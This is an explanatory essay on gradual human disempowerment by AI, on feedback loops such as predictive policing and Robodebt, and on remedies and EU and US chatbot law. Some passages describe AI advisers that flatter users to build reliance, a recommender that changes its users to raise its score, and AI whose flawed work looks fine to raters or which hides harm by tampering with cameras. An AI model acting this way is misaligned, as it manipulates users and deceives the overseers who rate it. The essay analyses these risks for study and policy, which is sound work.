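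Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI with today's "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. If machines also did the policing, a government would have less reason to fear a revolt or a mutiny.

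**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out. That limit disappears if AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar personality in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

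Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to keep the others in check could move the problem instead of solving it. For instance, if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people living on those payments would depend even more on a government that had less need of them and less reason to listen to them. Companies enriched by AI could also pay for lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

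Links between the three systems can make a loss of human influence grow when it would otherwise fade. Suppose half of any loss carries over to the next year within the same system, and each system also passes on 30% of its loss to each of the other two. A system on its own would recover, because a loss of 1 point would shrink to 0.5 and then 0.25. But if all three have lost 1 point, a year later each has lost 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 points, and the losses keep growing. If public resistance meant that losses were multiplied by 0.9 each year instead of 1.1, they would fade. These numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate real ones.

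Kulveit and colleagues' argument allows for a mild ending, in which people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy and the state are for, and a severe one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They consider even the mild ending an enormous loss of human potential, and they believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

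### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a single event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, job losses and other harms from AI each do limited damage, but together they weaken institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

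Suppose a severe shock comes once every ten years. If society fails to recover from one such shock in a thousand, the chance of collapse within a century is about 1%. If the smaller harms raise the failure rate to one in twenty, the chance is about 40%. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss the smaller harms, which caused most of the risk.

In Kasirzadeh's account, a catastrophe requires a shock, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen in a growing and peaceful economy. Accumulating damage should show up as more frequent crises and slower recoveries, but gradual disempowerment might look like prosperity for a long time.

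Harms can accumulate without a feedback loop, just as ten unrelated illnesses can weaken a patient. Kasirzadeh argues that AI's harms would also reinforce one another, but a society could become fragile even if they did not, so her account depends less on the strength of any loop. For the same reason, evidence of many separate harms is not evidence that they reinforce one another.

### Would people push back?

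In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. People usually resist a technology that is ruining them. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 the Hollywood screenwriters' union went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

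Jedlička adds that a single worldwide decline is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union, for example, has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States. People also tend to resist what they feel is taking away their freedom, so AI systems that monitor or direct them may provoke a backlash. He expects conflict between those whose living depends on AI and those who have lost out to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops.

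His criticism is partly unfair. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would be poorly directed, and in one of Critch's versions people ask their governments to shut the companies down. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that the existing damping loops, such as strikes and elections, will lose their force. They do consider these loops, but they may give up on them too early.

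Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Resistance could succeed while AI companies and governments still depend on large numbers of people, but the same protest might achieve little once they do not. Jedlička's historical examples come from societies that still needed their workers, and he grants that even there the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks, and that the gradual path could continue for a long time before any revolt.

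Resistance could break the loop without being peaceful or wise, so a society might avoid disempowerment through a conflict that was itself disastrous. Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, but his argument is less reassuring about how things would end.

### Would AI systems warn their users?

Another objection is that AI could help people keep control. An aligned AI, meaning one that does what its users want, could tell them that they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates gradual disempowerment as about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control than they have now.

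In the comments on Christiano's post in 2019, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. He thought that if they had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose control altogether. He therefore expected one of these two extremes rather than a long decline.

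Christiano accepted that the decline could be short. He also expected developers to avoid crude failures, such as AI that kills people or tampers with cameras to hide what it has done. He had in mind a subtler problem, in which everything would look fine to the people rating the AI's work, and they would need to understand facts beyond human comprehension to see what was wrong. If their ratings also trained their advisers, the advisers would have little incentive to correct them.

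Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. Society could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions, because companies and governments would give many of those instructions under competitive pressure. Suppose a minister asks an honest AI adviser whether to automate the civil service. The adviser may correctly answer that automating would weaken voters' influence but that refusing would leave the country behind its rivals, and the minister may still decide to automate.

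They accept part of the objection, since their list of remedies includes AI delegates that would represent people's interests. The remaining disagreement is about whether ordinary people would have such delegates, and whether the delegates could act together or only give advice. If the delegates could negotiate binding agreements among rivals, they would remove some of the pressure on the minister.

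An adviser's training could also give it a reason to make people dependent. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI's advice some of the time. If ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then

next ε = (1 − δ) × present ε + η × (1 − present ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.10 and δ at 0.02, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and the share eventually settles at 83%.

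The adviser in this model earns a reward for approval in each round. Flattery or other messages that build reliance may reduce its reward now but give it more influence later, so they increase its total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. A company that tested only short conversations would miss the change. The model shows that this incentive can exist, not that any current chatbot acts on it. An adviser trained on a different reward might not have this incentive.

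### Which steps have evidence?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. Delegating decisions to AI does not show that people have lost control of them, because they may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. A loss of control is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to restore it.

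| Step | Best support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Histories of taxation, armies and schooling; states that live on oil income | No state has ever stopped needing nearly all its people |
| Competition leads organisations to give up safeguards | Uber's disabled brake | Some industries have competed to be safer |
| A loss of influence in one system speeds losses in the others | The tobacco industry's influence on laws and public attitudes | No measurements for AI |
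| People cannot reverse the process in time | Slow corrections, such as Robodebt's | Robodebt did end |
| The loss becomes permanent | Theoretical argument | No observed case |

The first step has the longest historical record, but the comparison with oil states is loose. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Retired people also do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them substantial pensions. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, and who expect to grow old themselves. Evidence from existing societies can't settle the dispute, because none has had a population that was mostly unnecessary to the state.

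Ownership might also protect people, if enough of them held shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues counter with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This too is an analogy, and it only partly supports their argument, because losing power to other people is much less severe than being unable to meet basic needs.

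Studies of individual users do not fill these gaps. Doctors who use AI may lose skill, but that is far from a loss of influence over hospitals. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they looked for in chats.

The early steps have real support, while the later ones rest mainly on reasoning and analogy. This is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of catastrophe, but a weaker reason to dismiss the hypothesis, because people might find out that a loss was permanent only when it was too late to act.

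### The race between AI developers

Companies that build AI are in this kind of competition too. A company that keeps its safety standards falls behind, and Critch gives the resulting race to the bottom as an example of a robust agent-agnostic process.

Suppose one company would reach some dangerous capability in week 100 and its rival in week 101. If only the leader pauses for six weeks, the capability arrives just one week later, and the rival has it first. If both pause for six weeks, it arrives six weeks later. Each company might prefer the joint pause, but neither can bring it about alone.

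A six-week pause could postpone a dangerous capability by much less than six weeks for two reasons. Rivals might develop the capability first, as in the example, which would support Critch's view that the process continues no matter who drops out. Or the company might lose little time if it continued smaller-scale research during the pause. In that case, the small effect would be better evidence about that pause than about the race.

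If a leading company slowed down voluntarily, that would be some evidence against the bleakest view of the race, in which none ever would. It would also fit Jedlička's point that expectations about advanced AI can change how companies develop it. A better test would be how other developers responded. Critch acknowledges that companies in some industries have at times competed to improve safety, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rival countries have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such agreements are hard to reach because countries, unlike companies, have no higher authority that can impose rules on all of them.

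### What would count as early evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture AI systems produce. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and policing.

Most of these figures would measure how much people had delegated, which, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue, differs from how much control they had lost. We would learn more from watching what happens when people try to resist or reverse the change.

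| Event | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls sharply | Public services and voters' influence then decline | Both hold up, paid for by taxes on AI |
| A country restricts AI | It falls behind and drops its rules | It keeps its rules and stays prosperous and secure |
| An institution tries to take back an automated task | This becomes slower and more expensive over the years | It remains about as easy as before |
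| One AI developer slows down | Rivals overtake it, and it stops doing so | Rivals slow down too, or governments require it |

No single case would be decisive. A country might drop its AI rules because they were badly written, and a developer might fall behind because its product was worse. But the hypothesis predicts that reversals will become harder across many countries and industries at once, which separate local causes would not easily explain.

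Income figures might give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. As with the bank's loan model, observers might not be able to tell from the first years whether the gain was above 1.

An increase in the time it takes to undo harmful automated systems may be a sign that appears well before wages fall. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, while the Australian government took about five years from the first legal warning to stop averaging incomes. These two cases are too different to show a trend. The hypothesis would gain support if similar institutions took longer and longer to correct similar mistakes because they no longer employed anyone who could do the work.

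## How can a harmful loop be detected and broken?

A harmful system is easier to undo when someone notices the problem early, but the usual tests before release are badly suited to finding feedback loops. A tester gives the model a fixed set of inputs and scores each output, so the model's answers cannot affect later inputs. For example, a bank that tests a loan model on last year's records cannot see how borrowers would react to the new model's interest rates.

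*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing a reviewer would forbid. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same account until the person finds other explanations hard to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu call the tendency to underestimate such harm "trajectory neglect", where a trajectory is the whole sequence of uses and the changes in the people involved. Longer test conversations don't solve the problem if the tester still scores only the last answer.

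They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. First, it is less noticeable. A dangerous answer is a text that anyone can copy and inspect, whereas a gradual loss of interest in other people's views leaves no such clear evidence. Second, its cause is hard to establish, since someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it or may use it because they are isolated. Third, it is hard to measure. A tester can repeat a test of a chatbot's answers exactly, but a researcher who studies people must choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average may hide those who come to harm. If a chatbot makes 10% of users lonelier by 0.9 points and the other 90% less lonely by 0.1 points, the average change is zero.

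Li, Jiang and Liu argue that finding no problems in a sample of answers is not enough to show that months of use are safe. They present no new measurements, and they do not claim that slow harms are worse than sudden ones.

### Mapping the loop

The easiest way to detect a harmful loop is to draw a diagram of every route by which an output could come back as an input. Each arrow in the diagram links two quantities, and the analyst marks whether a rise in the first raises or lowers the second. If a loop has an even number of arrows marked "lowers", an error comes back in the same direction. If the number is odd, the error comes back in the opposite direction and tends to cancel itself.

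On a causal map of predictive policing, every arrow on the route from forecasts through patrols to recorded offences marks an increase. The route through deterrence includes an arrow marking a decrease, because patrols may prevent crime. The map cannot show which route is stronger, so researchers need field data such as Jabri's to find out.

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) recommends maps that include institutions as well as users. In one example, a city's service recommends civic information, and groups that click less become less visible. If the council also uses engagement figures to set its agenda, those groups could lose influence over the agenda too, an effect that tests of the recommender alone would not cover.

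Leveson's hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), makes the mapping more systematic. Engineers use it in fields such as aviation and car-making. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, including the information that comes back to each controller.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone might give an unsafe command, for example because information was wrong, late or missing.

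There are four ways for a command to be unsafe, and with hindsight Robodebt supplies an example of each.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The department does not ask employers for fortnightly pay records |
| Someone gives it when they should not | The department raises a debt against a person who never saw the letter |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The debt comes first, and the person must then disprove it |
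| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Averaging continues after tribunal members rule against it |

In the last step of STPA, an analyst would ask why the department acted this way. One reason is that it averaged the incomes of people who did not reply, so a letter sent to an old address could produce a debt just as a real overpayment could. Another is that a successful appeal changed one person's file but did not change the method. An analyst could have found both weaknesses in 2015 without knowing any error rates, though they are much easier to see in hindsight.

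STPA does not estimate the gain, and analysts can examine only the routes they think of. For example, Facebook's staff could have mapped the News Feed carefully in 2017 and still left out a Polish political party's social media team.

### Simulating possible futures

Simulation can add rough numbers to a map of the loop. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* describes FairSense, a tool published in 2025 that simulates a system under many randomly generated futures and tests which conditions change the results most, so that developers know what to monitor.

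The bank's loan loop shows why this second stage is useful. With a gain of 0.8 and 1 point of new error a year, the error settles at 5 points. A 10% increase in the new error raises that level to 5.5 points, but a 10% increase in the gain raises it to 8.3. A bank that can afford only one study should therefore measure the gain.

Simulated users can also reveal behaviour that fixed tests miss, such as the targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues found. But Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a simulated user's distress or dependence is not evidence that real people would feel the same. Someone also has to choose how the simulated people react, and that choice may affect the result, as it did in the Oakland policing simulation.

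### Keeping some people outside the loop

Once a system is running, the strongest evidence of a loop comes from a control group of randomly chosen people whom the system does not influence. In the hospital example, high-risk patients look low-risk in the records because the model's scores led staff to give them extra care. If staff never see the scores of a random 5% of patients, those patients' records show what happens without that extra care. Some of them may miss care that would have helped, so a hospital could justify withholding the scores only while it was unsure whether the care worked.

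A control group of scattered individuals gives misleading results when the system's effects spread to them too, as they can when publishers adapt to a feed. Researchers can instead assign whole towns to the treatment or control group, but each participant then provides much less information. Suppose 20 towns each supply 5,000 people, and differences between towns account for 1% of the variation in people's answers. The average for all 100,000 participants is then about as precise as an average from 2,000 people picked independently.

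Long-term follow-up can reveal slow changes in users, but it cannot show what caused them unless researchers also randomly assign some of the conditions. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a four-week study in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people a type of chatbot and a type of conversation. Neither had a significant effect on people's outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they already felt worse. Four weeks could also be too short to detect a loop that takes months to complete.

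Follow-up can also reduce users' privacy, because detecting a pattern in someone's conversations may mean storing them. Li, Jiang and Liu recommend consent, limited storage and secure access, and warn against building psychological profiles of users in the name of safety.

### What a lender learns from random approvals

Random selection can also fill the gap in a lender's records. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. It breaks even when one borrower in six defaults, so it rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 16.7%. This year it rejects 10,000 people with an average predicted risk of 25%. It then lends to 200 of them, chosen at random.

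| | If the model is right (25% default) | If the model is wrong (10% default) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Result of the 200 loans | $100,000 loss | $80,000 profit |
| Result of lending to 10,000 such people next year | $5 million loss | $4 million profit |

If 20 of the 200 default, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%, which is below the break-even point. The bank has risked about $100,000 to find out whether it is giving up $4 million a year. Even if the bank thinks there is only a 3% chance that the model is this wrong, the test is worth the money.

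The result is much less informative about any one group. If 20 of the 200 are self-employed and two of them default, the true default rate for self-employed people could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. To learn whether the model is unfair to self-employed people, the bank would have to approve more of them.

The test also does not measure how much high interest rates themselves cause defaults. To measure that, the bank would have to assign rates at random as well. If higher rates raised defaults from 10% to 12%, the bank would need about 3,800 borrowers at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Discovering that a model rejects good customers is therefore much easier than measuring the gain of the loop through interest rates.

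The loans can harm borrowers as well as the bank. If the model is right, 50 people take on debts they cannot repay. The bank could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans or leaving out the riskiest applicants, but it would learn nothing about the people it left out. Defaults may also take years to appear, and the model keeps rejecting people in the meantime.

### Changing the data

Random approvals weaken a loop by adding evidence that the model did not select. The urn correction for police records reweights the evidence instead. AI developers can limit model collapse by keeping human writing in their training data. Strong evidence supports these methods, but most of it comes from mathematics and experiments on models. Nobody has shown how much reweighting would change patrols in a real city.

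Fixing the data can also replace one harmful behavior with another that is harder to detect, as filtering the training data did for Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot. And better data cannot repair a loop that has changed someone's actual circumstances, as it did for the plumber who could not borrow to buy a van.

### Changing the goal

Developers can stop rewarding clicks or ratings and reward something closer to what people want. Facebook tried this with its 2018 ranking change, but the change created a new loop because publishers could raise the new measure by provoking people.

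Long-term outcomes are a safer goal only if the system cannot improve its score by changing its users, as Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender did. A better measure would come from outside the system, such as whether a user still endorses a decision months later, though a persuasive chatbot could influence that answer too.

Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings on real feeds and found that they reduced polarization only slightly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let testers' doubts block a launch even when user metrics looked good. This limits the influence of user approval, but approval is still used as a reward.

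Arguing with users instead of agreeing with them may backfire. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. They suggest that an assistant should state its uncertainty and offer relevant alternatives, without becoming confrontational whenever a conversation repeats itself.

### Slowing the loop

The five-second trading halt in the Flash Crash is the clearest case of a pause followed by recovery. A pause works best when people or other damping loops can use the time to correct the error. But it can also create its own reinforcing loop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors then had a reason to sell before a halt could stop them, and their selling pushed prices towards the limit. The market closed early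 on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

Developers can release a system to a few people first and expand in stages. Each stage has to last longer than one cycle of the loop, and the developer has to measure the harm the loop might cause. OpenAI tested its flattering update on a small group, but mainly measured whether users liked the model.

Basir also proposes automatic triggers that restore an earlier version when a measured error passes a limit. This works even if nobody knows the gain. In the bank's loan loop, a limit of 5 points would stop the model in year 5 if the gain were 1.1 and in year 7 if it were 0.9. But restoring an earlier version does not undo the effects the later one has already had. For example, people who turned off X's algorithm still followed the accounts they had found through it.

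In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) argues for stricter controls, such as rate limits and approval gates, that make harmful states impossible to reach. Basir reasons that a system that runs long enough will eventually reach any harmful state it can reach, but this claim is too strong. If the chance of reaching such a state is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance never exceeds 2%. Hard limits still make sense where the harm is irreversible and engineers can measure how close it is, as with a limit on trading losses. A limit on a person's dependence on a chatbot is much harder to set.

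### Giving outsiders the power to stop it

Appeals could stop a faulty method, as well as correct individual decisions, if an agency promised to suspend the method after, say, ten successful appeals on the same ground. Robodebt would have passed that limit if one in 1,000 of the people with averaged debts in January 2017 had appealed successfully.

Such a rule would give officials a reason to settle strong cases before a ruling, as Robodebt officials tried to do with Masterton's, so the count should include cases the agency abandons.

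Independent audits are also less reliable if the organisation being audited chooses the evidence, as happened with the Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt. Where companies choose and pay their own auditors, lenient auditors may also win more work.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to act on harms it could otherwise ignore. RealPage's settlement, for instance, restricted the data its software may use, though it is too early to tell whether rents will fall. But the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from looking for harm that develops slowly, because a study that finds such harm could be used as evidence in court.

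### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain.

High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but generally not social media feeds or general chatbots. The wording about continued learning may leave another gap. A bank that freezes its model and replaces it once a year might argue that no version keeps learning, although the loop through its loan records would be the same.

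The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had come out.

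The Digital Services Act (DSA) already applies, and it is better suited to harm that builds slowly. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had done neither adequately for its For You feed. In the alleged loop, users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more of them.

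*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the accusation as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. They also said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. TikTok can still contest the finding, but faces a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue if the Commission confirms it.

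Because these articles concern the assessment and reduction of risk, the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made a particular user ill, which avoids much of the attribution problem. For the same reason, a breach would not prove that the loop is strong, and the experiments on feeds give reason for caution about assuming that it is.

In February, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll and other features, and TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission made similar allegations about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

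### What US states require of chatbots

US states have focused on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by 1 September. California has since replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes the law that New York added on 28 October.

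| Law | Duties that address harm that builds up | Duties that address single messages or incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve state laws, three in force and nine starting in 2027 | Ten protect minors, generally with measures against emotional dependency; three require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs of crisis | All require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and referral to help after signs of suicidal thoughts |
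| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Limits on memory, notifications and time; measures against encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | Crisis response; measures against sexual content and claims to be human |
| New York's new law, from January 2027 | Bans on flattery and on encouraging secrecy with users under 18 | Ban on sexually explicit messages to users under 18 |

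Adam's Law intervenes most directly in the loop. By default, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. The chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into new ones, except for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator adds effective safeguards. One such safeguard is to stop the chatbot from using its memory to reinforce earlier exchanges on risky topics.

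These limits have gaps. The daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child can switch to another company's. Turning off memory between conversations leaves the chatbot's earlier replies in the current one, and those replies were the strongest influence in the delusional conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied.

Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the law requires operators to either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. It also requires independent audits, as well as a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot reaches users. An assessment before release cannot measure the effects of long use, because no child has yet used the new version for months.

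The rules on flattery are also hard to apply to a loop. Adam's Law refers to praise "disproportionate to the context", and a reviewer could find every reply proportionate even if the conversation as a whole only supported the child's view. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined, which raises the question of when ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behaviour.

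Most of the duties aimed at gradual harm protect only minors. An adult in a delusional spiral, such as Eugene Torres, would usually get a notice that he was talking to an AI and, if he expressed suicidal thoughts, a referral to a crisis line.
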